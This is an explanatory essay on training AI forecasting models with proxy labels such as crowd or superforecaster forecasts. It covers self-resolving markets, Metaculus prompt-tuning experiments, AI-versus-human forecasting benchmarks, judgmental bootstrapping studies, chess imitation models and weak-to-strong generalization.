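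The corrected scores are noisier because their variance is divided by (1 − e₁ − e₀)², which in this example makes it about 2.8 times as large for any given share of Yes answers. If the provisional answers were barely better than guesses, the noise would overwhelm the score.

An organiser can estimate the error rates by counting, across many similar questions, how often one report says Yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. These counts give three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and the overall frequency of the event. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which everyone reports the opposite of the truth, so the organiser needs to know whether the event happens more or less than half the time.

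This only works if forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is given. Forecasters who share a mistake will agree closely, and the method will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* acknowledges that, without outcomes, no method can guarantee honest forecasts if people share side information that lets them coordinate their answers. The method also needs many questions of the same kind, so it suits a hundred questions about whether published studies will replicate, but not a one-off question about a Mars landing.

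### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also use its own last forecast in place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one in which people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

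r·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)),

where p is their forecast, p₀ is the one just before it and r is the final forecast. Someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.24 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so people can't profit by all giving the same number.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's answers and has some evidence of their own, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. An earlier participant might try to mislead them, but later participants bring enough independent evidence to make this unprofitable. Participants near the end could have more influence over the final forecast, so they get a flat fee.

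Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes that people update their beliefs perfectly, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and know all this about each other. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the outcome, and that there are enough informed people to take part. Srinivasan and colleagues say that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions. But when an ordinary market is wrong, anyone who knew better can profit once the outcome is known. In a self-resolving market, a mistake that everyone shares is also in the final forecast, so nobody loses money because of it.

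There is little practical evidence for self-resolving markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the outcomes, so the accuracy of their prices doesn't show that a self-resolving market would work. The review compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth.

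Astral Codex Ten suggests linking markets in a chain, which would reduce the need to tie up money for decades. A market today on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100 could pay according to the price of a similar market five years from now, which would pay according to the price of another five years later, and so on until the real outcome. However, today's traders would only need to predict the price in five years, so they would lose nothing from a mistake that the market still made then.

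### From short-range skill to long-range trust

All of these methods work better with accurate forecasters, and researchers usually identify those people from short-range questions. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that superforecasters earned their reputation on more than 400 questions that resolved quickly, about events that the question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and his coauthors expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to shrink as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. Testing this takes many questions, because if a group gives 300 separate events a 1% chance each and the true chance is 3%, on average nine will happen instead of three.

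The nuclear forecasts give some reason to trust people with good short-range records. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists at five years, and their lead was larger at 10 and 25 years. Yet skill on one long-range question may not help with another. The specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years than the generalists, and no war occurred. Over 100 years, however, the two groups gave almost the same average probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record makes little difference to the long-range forecast.

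The 2022 tournament had a similar result. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about existential threats, especially from AI. The two groups had four months to persuade each other and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither moved much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks was close to zero, so the most accurate people were not consistently on one side. Short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasting, but a developer can't choose between the experts' labels and the superforecasters' by comparing their accuracy so far.

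Better evidence would come from following the same people over increasing horizons. When the next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, researchers can check whether the people who were accurate after three years were also accurate after eight. To be useful for training, the comparison should treat each subject separately, because the nuclear specialists had an advantage but the border specialists did not.

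Tetlock and colleagues suggest that sceptics and optimists should agree in advance on what would change their minds. The nuclear specialists' advantage over generalists had an effect size of 0.40. Sceptics might predict an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while optimists might predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both predictions are bell curves, another result of 0.40 would be about 800 times as likely under the optimists' prediction as under the sceptics'. A result near zero would be only about four times as likely under the sceptics' prediction as under the optimists'.

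Developers can also look for short-range events that give early warning of long-range ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing several indicators that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to each other. If the indicators do predict the outcome, a forecaster's accuracy on them would be a better reason to trust their long-range forecast than general forecasting skill. For an event that has never happened, whether the indicators predict it is a matter of judgement.

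### Conditions that never come true

A conditional question never resolves if its condition doesn't occur. If a developer asks 2,000 questions, each about the effects of a different policy change with a 5% chance of being adopted, only about 100 will ever resolve. Human forecasts are available for all 2,000, but nobody will be able to check about 1,900 of them against outcomes.

The 100 that do resolve can also mislead readers about cause and effect. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and would kill 400,000 people if severe and 100,000 if mild without a mask mandate. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case, but governments impose one in 80% of severe pandemics and only 20% of mild ones. The expected number of deaths is then 272,000 with a mandate and 160,000 without one. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who compared them would conclude that mandates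 increase deaths. A model trained on these forecasts could make the same mistake when asked whether to impose a mandate.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference between this forecast and one without the policy is an estimate of the policy's effect. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy, so they used reciprocal scoring.

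Another approach is to condition on the circumstances that affect both the policy and the result, such as how severe the pandemic is. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something like this, though no studies show how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

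The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, both with and without a change to one decision, which gives them outcome labels for causal questions that would never resolve in the real world. They could use these labels to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones, although the loss may be different for real policies.

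## Does matching the crowd hold a model at the crowd's level?

A model trained to match a crowd's forecasts can do better than the crowd, because it never reproduces those forecasts exactly and some of what it leaves out is error. But the same training also pulls the model towards the crowd when the model has better evidence. This drawback matters more now that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

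### What the model learns

Let x be the evidence the model has on a question, c the crowd's forecast and f the model's forecast. Questions that look alike to the model can have different crowd forecasts, perhaps because different people answered, or because the crowd had read something the model hadn't. If the developer trains on squared error, the average error for a given x is

(f − E[c|x])² + Var(c|x).

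E[c|x] is the average crowd forecast on questions with that evidence, and Var(c|x) is the variance of those forecasts. The model affects only the first term, so its best answer is E[c|x]. If the crowd gives 20% on half of these questions and 40% on the other half, the model learns to answer 30%.

The log score gives the same result. Penalizing the absolute difference between f and c would instead train the model to predict the crowd's median forecast.

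Now let p be the best probability anyone could give from x alone. It equals the true probability q only if x includes all the evidence available at the question date. The crowd's forecast can then be split into three parts:

c = p + b + e.

The crowd's average error on questions with evidence x is b, and e is the remaining error, which averages zero. A model that has learned E[c|x] outputs p + b, which includes the crowd's bias but not e.

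### Winning by leaving things out

If y is the outcome, the expected Brier scores for a given x are

model: p(1 − p) + b²

crowd: p(1 − p) + b² + Var(e) − 2Cov(e, y).

The covariance, Cov(e, y), is positive if the crowd tends to go above its usual forecast on questions that later resolve Yes. The bias adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which is better. The model beats the crowd exactly when

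Var(e) > 2Cov(e, y).

In the example with crowd forecasts of 20% and 40%, suppose 30% of the events happen overall, so the crowd has no bias. The winner depends on how much more often the events happen when the crowd forecasts 40% than when it forecasts 20%.

| Events that happen when the crowd says 20% | Events that happen when it says 40% | Crowd's Brier score | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
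| 30% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the top row, the difference between the crowd's two forecasts is pure noise, and the model gains by ignoring it. In the bottom row, the difference is real information that the model lacks. The model and the crowd tie in the middle row, where the frequency of the event changes by half as much as the crowd's forecast.

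Suppose e is information that the crowd weighs correctly plus independent noise. Then Cov(e, y) equals the variance of the information, so the model beats the crowd if the noise has the larger variance, and they tie if the two variances are equal.

Psychologists have seen this effect in simple formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements, some of which outperformed the clinicians.

A larger crowd is harder to beat because averaging more forecasts removes more noise. Suppose each person's forecast has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04), and everyone shares some information that the model lacks, which improves their Brier scores by 0.004. Averaging five people's forecasts reduces the noise variance to 0.008, so the model's Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.004. Averaging 40 reduces it to 0.001, so the crowd beats the model by 0.003.

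But with enough training questions, the model would be the same in both cases, because the average crowd forecast for each x doesn't depend on how many people answered. A developer who can pay for 200 forecasts may therefore do better to ask five people about each of 40 similar questions than to ask 40 people about each of five questions. Each label would be noisier, but training averages out the noise across questions.

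The model can also reach the crowd's level if it has the same information as the crowd. In the bottom row of the table, a model that saw the same news would learn to answer 20% or 40% depending on that news, and its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to the crowd's 0.20. Extra evidence helps in this way only if the crowd's forecasts respond to it.

### When the model has better evidence

AI systems can use sources that few human forecasters would find or be able to read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent that read Amharic election results in PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. The agent belongs to Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with.

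Suppose a document like this raises the probability of an event to 60%, but the crowd hasn't read it and stays at 30%. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 30% has an expected score of

0.6 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33.

Training on the crowd's forecast still favours the 30% answer. Against a label of 0.3, the 60% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 and the 30% forecast has zero. The crowd's forecast is the same with or without the document, so a model trained on enough cases like this learns to ignore such documents.

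This can happen even with a perfectly calibrated crowd. Suppose that half of the unread documents raise the probability to 60% and the other half lower it to zero. The crowd gives 30% every time, and 30% of the events happen. A model that used the documents correctly would have an average Brier score of 0.12, but one trained to match the crowd would score 0.21, the same as the crowd. Recalibrating the crowd's forecasts would not help, because the labels are 30% for both groups of questions.

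The same labels can therefore improve one model and make another worse. Before training, a model's excess Brier score is its squared distance from p, and after training it is b². If the crowd's bias is 5 points, a model that usually misses p by 15 points improves by 0.02. A model that usually misses by 3 points gets worse by 0.0016.

### Tuning prompts to match the community

Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, ran an experiment in June 2025 that comes close to testing this. He looked for prompts that made language models forecast well, and scored the models' forecasts against the *community prediction*, a median of Metaculus users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

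Wilson chose open yes-or-no questions with more than 15 forecasters, using 112 for tuning and 230 for testing. The models received recent news about each question but no background description. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts with the help of web research, and Wilson's program scored the forecasts each prompt produced. Gemini then revised and combined the five best prompts to make 25 more, and repeated this until the program had tried 100.

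The score for a forecast f, when the community's forecast is c, was

100 × [c(log₂ f + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − f) + 1)].

A forecast of 50% scores zero. Copying the community's forecast gets the highest possible score, which averaged 38.8 on the test questions. The table shows three models' scores on those questions with Metaculus's standard prompt and with the two best prompts from tuning.

| Model | Standard prompt | Better tuned prompt | Other tuned prompt |
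|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 11.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 | 19.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 18.11 | 16.28 |

The weakest model improved most and the strongest not at all, and only GPT-4.1-nano's improvement was statistically significant. The prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 also raised the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models, but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tuned instructions may therefore suit OpenAI's models rather than improve forecasting in general.

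Wilson acknowledges that the score penalises a bot for forecasting better than the crowd. In the example where the crowd says 30% and the evidence supports 60%, a bot scores 11.9 for forecasting 30% and −14.6 for forecasting 60%. If the bot were scored on outcomes instead, it would average −24.8 for forecasting 30% and 2.9 for forecasting 60%.

This problem rarely arises with weak bots. As a check, Wilson scored bots from an earlier tournament against the community's forecasts. This ranked OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in the same order as scoring against outcomes had, although the margins of error overlapped.

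Metaculus then entered GPT-4.1 in its live tournament in autumn 2025, once with the standard prompt and once with a tuned prompt that had brought its forecasts closer to the community's. The tournament scored forecasts against outcomes, and the tuned prompt made GPT-4.1 less accurate. Over about 350 questions, it averaged 2.76 points a question with the tuned prompt and 4.71 with the standard one.

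Metaculus published the result in May 2026, in the second part of its prompt-engineering analysis, and suggested several explanations that it hasn't tested. The community's forecasts may have been out of date, so a bot lost points for responding to the latest news. Tuning may have taught the model to match opinions rather than facts. Tuning also used a single forecast, whereas Metaculus's bots normally combine five, so the best prompt for one forecast may not have been the best for a combination. Finally, the tuning questions may have differed too much from the tournament's, which include numeric as well as yes-or-no questions.

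The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 15.02 out of a possible 38.8, so much of the gap between its forecasts and the community's was presumably its own error. Moving its forecasts towards the community's should still have helped on most questions, unless the community was badly out of date.

Luck may also have contributed. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots on 297 questions. GPT-4.1 with a tuned prompt came seventh with an average score of 6.84, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at its ordinary reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt was not in the top 12, so if it took part, the tuned version beat it. The 95% interval for the tuned bot's average ran from 3.10 to 10.57, so a two-point difference in one season is weak evidence, although comparing bots on the same questions removes some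 of the noise.

The experiment also changed only GPT-4.1's prompt, not its weights. A prompt can encourage caution or make a model argue both sides, but a search through 100 prompts can't teach it nearly as much about the crowd's habits as training on thousands of forecasts could. A direct test would train two copies of a strong model, one on crowd forecasts and one on outcomes, and score both on new questions after they resolve.

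### How close AI is to the best human forecasters

When crowds were much more accurate than any model, a developer could usually assume that moving a model's forecasts closer to the crowd's would make them more accurate. In 2026 the best systems came close enough to the accuracy of top human forecasters to put that assumption in doubt.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. If Cassi AI's system, which led the others, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

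Half of ForecastBench's questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and stock prices, where an AI can quickly look up and analyse past figures. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about unusual events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecaster median on those questions as well.

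Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. It said the forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Research from the Good Judgment Project had found that teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also questioned whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or mostly repeating the market prices available to them.

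The age of the human forecasts is a problem for the comparison. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions once, and the AI systems have answered an entirely different set. The benchmark therefore has to adjust for how hard the questions are. For market questions, it does this by comparing each forecaster with the market. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

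Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions matters less for training labels, because a developer who asks each panelist for one forecast per question and takes the median gets much the same thing that ForecastBench measured. If AI systems have caught up with that median, it may no longer be more accurate than the model it trains, even if forecasts from a team of superforecasters working together would be.

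Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving bots and its Pro forecasters the same new questions. The Pros, chosen for their past accuracy, have three days to answer and can discuss one another's forecasts. Each bot has an hour and a half and can't see the Pros' answers. For the final comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

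On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). A score of zero means the teams are level. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against Pros | Statistically clear lead for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
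| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In July, Good Judgment could still cite the Pros' large lead in the older tournaments. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer result in December. The p-value for the remaining gap in summer was 0.935, which means that equally accurate teams would very often differ by at least that much.

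Nine of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Most bots also remained far behind, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. The sample was also too small to establish equality. The 95% interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the best bots could still have been several points worse.

The spring results suggest that the two teams made different mistakes. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest. Training the bots only on the Pros' forecasts would pull them towards the Pros on all of the questions, which would improve their forecasts on some and worsen them on others.

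AI systems have improved in open contests too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and Preseen's AI came third. De Neufville reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Hindustan Times reported the first AI victory in September. The Cup has about 50 questions a season, so luck can affect the rankings a lot, and de Neufville considers it closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head test.

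These results come mainly from specialised systems that combine several models with search and other tools. Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. A developer who starts with one of these models may therefore be close to the point where training on crowd forecasts stops improving it. But the tests mostly covered events within a few months, so they can't show whether AI has caught up on questions about 2040.

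### Why the training score can't show who is ahead

A developer can't find that point by measuring how closely the model matches the crowd, because that measure doesn't show whether the true probability is above or below the crowd's forecast. In the earlier example, the crowd says 30% and the true probability is 60%. If one model forecasts 60% and another forecasts 0%, both are 30 points from the crowd and have a squared error of 0.09 against its forecast. Against actual outcomes, their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.60.

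Averaging over more questions doesn't solve this. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a crowd has a bias of 5 points and unpredictable noise of 10 points. A forecaster who always gave the true probability would have an average squared error of 0.0125 against the crowd, while a model that had learned the crowd's bias would have an error of 0.0100. Training a model that started with the true probabilities could therefore reduce its measured error by a fifth while making its forecasts less accurate.

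A leaderboard that scored forecasts against market prices instead of outcomes would have the same problem. On resolved market questions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus puts the system's lead over the price at 0.022 in Brier score. On such a leaderboard, copying that price would have earned a perfect score, and both would have ranked below it.

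We can only tell whether a model forecasts better than the crowd by scoring both against the outcomes of many questions. Suppose a model gives the true probability on every question and the crowd is always 10 percentage points away. The model's Brier score is 0.01 lower (better) on average, but the difference varies by much more than that from question to question. With true probabilities near 30%, about 340 independent questions must resolve before the model's expected lead is twice its standard error. If the crowd is only 5 points away, the number rises to about 1,340.

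## Have models trained on human judgement outdone their teachers?

In other fields, models trained on people's judgements have often been more accurate than the people themselves. Sometimes this was because the model couldn't reproduce their mistakes, and sometimes because it had already learned more about the task than they knew. A model trained on crowd forecasts has less room to improve in the first way, because averaging has already removed much of the noise.

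### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

Psychologists found this effect decades ago using ordinary regression. They asked an expert to judge many cases, fitted a formula that predicted those judgements from the information the expert had seen, and then used the formula instead of the expert. They fitted the formula without using any outcomes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes named the method bootstrapping.

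In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality test and rated the patient from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each clinician's ratings. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinician.

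To explain the result, Goldberg used an equation that splits an expert's accuracy into two parts:

expert's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₛ measures how consistently the expert follows their own formula, and Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between the expert's formula and the best one. C is positive if the expert notices something useful that a weighted sum can't capture. The formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ, so replacing the expert with the formula gains G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) and loses the whole C term.

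Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and fitted a formula to the averages.

| | Typical clinician | Average of 29 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gain from removing inconsistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss of what the formula can't capture | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the formula | 0.31 | 0.33 |

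Averaging had already removed about half the inconsistency, which left less for the formula to remove, and the formula did slightly worse than the average it copied. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier condition for beating a crowd.

Other studies of groups have had mixed results. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 11 comparisons between people, mostly individual experts, and formulas fitted to their forecasts. The formulas were more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In one study, 16 sales managers predicted which insurance agents would succeed, and a formula fitted to their consensus did no better than their combined forecast. But in another, 98 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of new graduate students, and most of the formulas fitted to individual students beat the average forecast of all 98. Averaging that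 many people removes nearly all their independent noise, so the students probably shared an error that the formulas, which were weighted sums, couldn't reproduce.

### What the formula takes from the expert

If the formulas beat the experts by extracting their judgement and applying it consistently, an expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes describes a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For each of five tasks, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the right answers.

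| Task | Typical judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

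The fourth row comes from Dawes's 1971 study of an admissions committee and uses the committee's average rating as the judge. The formula beat that average, but the committee's figure is based on only 23 students.

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better, so most of the improvement came from using a weighted sum. The experts mainly contributed their knowledge of which factors mattered and in which direction. This makes the results less encouraging for forecasting models, because a large language model isn't limited to a weighted sum. It can learn how a crowd reacts to particular subjects, wordings and kinds of news, including reactions that a simple formula would leave out.

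### Experience leaves less to remove

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could safely use it when they had no outcomes to check it against, which is when a developer most needs a proxy label.

Later reviews found that the improvement depends on the judges' expertise. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, compared with 0.64 for the formulas. The formulas' lead was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies of group judgements. They also note that a proper test would use new cases, so their figures may overstate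 the formulas' accuracy.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which people could learn from feedback during the experiment. Across 52 tasks, the formulas had an average lead of 0.07, with a lead of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. They had no lead in four tasks on forecasting temperature and rainfall. Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right, and superforecasters have also had plenty of feedback on short-range questions. A model that copies superforecasters therefore probably has little inconsistency to remove, even before anyone takes their median.

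Removing inconsistency from experts' judgements also doesn't correct a mistaken rule behind them. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula reproduced their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The formula showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

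A formula trained on people's judgements can do worse than those people if it applies their mistakes more consistently. In the one comparison that the formulas lost, interviewers rated Israeli conscripts' chances of success, and researchers compared the ratings with later disciplinary offences. The interviewers gave higher ratings to independent recruits, though there was little reason to expect independence to prevent offences. The formula applied this rule every time, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.216 with the outcomes, compared with 0.230 for the interviewers' ratings.

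### Chess players who make different mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a chess model trained to predict the next move in human games could play better than everyone it had learned from. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess, using players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and was given only the text of the moves and the result, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

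The model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at the rates it has learned. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that copies the group perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near zero, it finds that move almost every time, because no single mistake is as common.

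Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its expected result is the average of its teachers' results. Lowering the temperature turns imitation into something like a majority vote. Even a model that imitates a single player who usually knows the best move but sometimes moves at random can then outplay that player.

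The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the weaker one. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

For the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but it rose by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at an important moment.

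Zhang and colleagues think the effect stopped at 1500 because the players' moves were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1000 chose the widest range of moves and those rated up to 1500 the narrowest. This is weak evidence about the cause, because there were only three models and skill changed along with variety. But the researchers also ran a simulation in which they controlled how much five artificial experts disagreed. The model beat the best expert when disagreement was high and the temperature was low.

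Voting does harm when most players make the same mistake. If six of the ten players make it and the other four find the best move, a low-temperature model makes the mistake every time, while a model at a temperature of 1 would still find the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results show a model removing errors, and are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

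### Averaging forecasts instead of voting on moves

Forecasts are easier to combine than chess moves because a model can give a number between two people's answers. A model trained on squared error learns the average of their forecasts, so if two people say 20% and 60% and the true probability is 40%, the model can beat both of them without lowering the sampling temperature.

But language models usually write their forecasts as text, which can undo the averaging. A model that has learned to imitate the same two people may write "20%" half the time and "60%" the other half. The developer can recover the average by asking the model many times and averaging its answers. Lowering the temperature instead would produce the most common answer, which on many questions may be a round number.

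Applying a low temperature to the event's own probability instead makes the forecast more extreme. With the usual formula, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, as Witkowski and colleagues' extremizing did. A temperature near zero turns 60% into nearly 100%, which is sensible for a chess player who has to choose one move but would ruin a forecaster's calibration.

If the labels are median forecasts from 40 superforecasters, most of this averaging has happened before training begins. The model's teachers are then more like the chess players rated up to 1500, whose remaining mistakes were less varied.

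### Strong models with weak teachers

The model in the chess study learned the game from its teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the student already knows more than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers for comparison.

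They reported the results as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the large model. It would have recovered none if it had only matched its teacher.

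The tests covered 22 sets of language questions, as well as chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The students consistently beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the training objective to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the most successful method trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. Recovery was particularly poor on chatbot preferences, where even the best method failed to recover most of the gap. No method worked consistently across all three kinds of task.

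The weak teachers' mistakes depended on the example, because the small models failed on those that were difficult for them. The large models therefore avoided learning some systematic error as well as noise, which is more than the chess study showed. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large models had already learned the tasks in their original training, so the labels mainly had to indicate which one to do. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) divides the improvement into correcting some of the wrong labels and extending what the student has learned to cases that the labels covered poorly.

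### When disagreement means improvement

Later theory makes the other explanation, that a student can't fit its teacher's errors, more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount that the two disagree. The reasoning is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the student could learn to give the true probabilities, and could also learn any mixture of two sets of forecasts that it could learn separately. Training then finds the learnable forecasts closest to the teacher's, and geometry guarantees that

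student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

where each term is an average squared distance.

For example, a crowd with a five-point bias and ten points of noise has a mean squared error of 0.0125. If a student learns the bias but can't predict the noise, its mean squared difference from the crowd is 0.0100, which leaves an error of 0.0025, all of it from bias. A student that couldn't learn the bias either would differ from the crowd by the full 0.0125 and have no error. A student that memorised every label would match the crowd exactly and be no more accurate.

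Even with this guarantee, a model that disagrees more with the crowd isn't necessarily better. If the crowd has read important news that the model hasn't, the model can't arrive at the true probabilities, and its disagreement may just mean that it is wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes.

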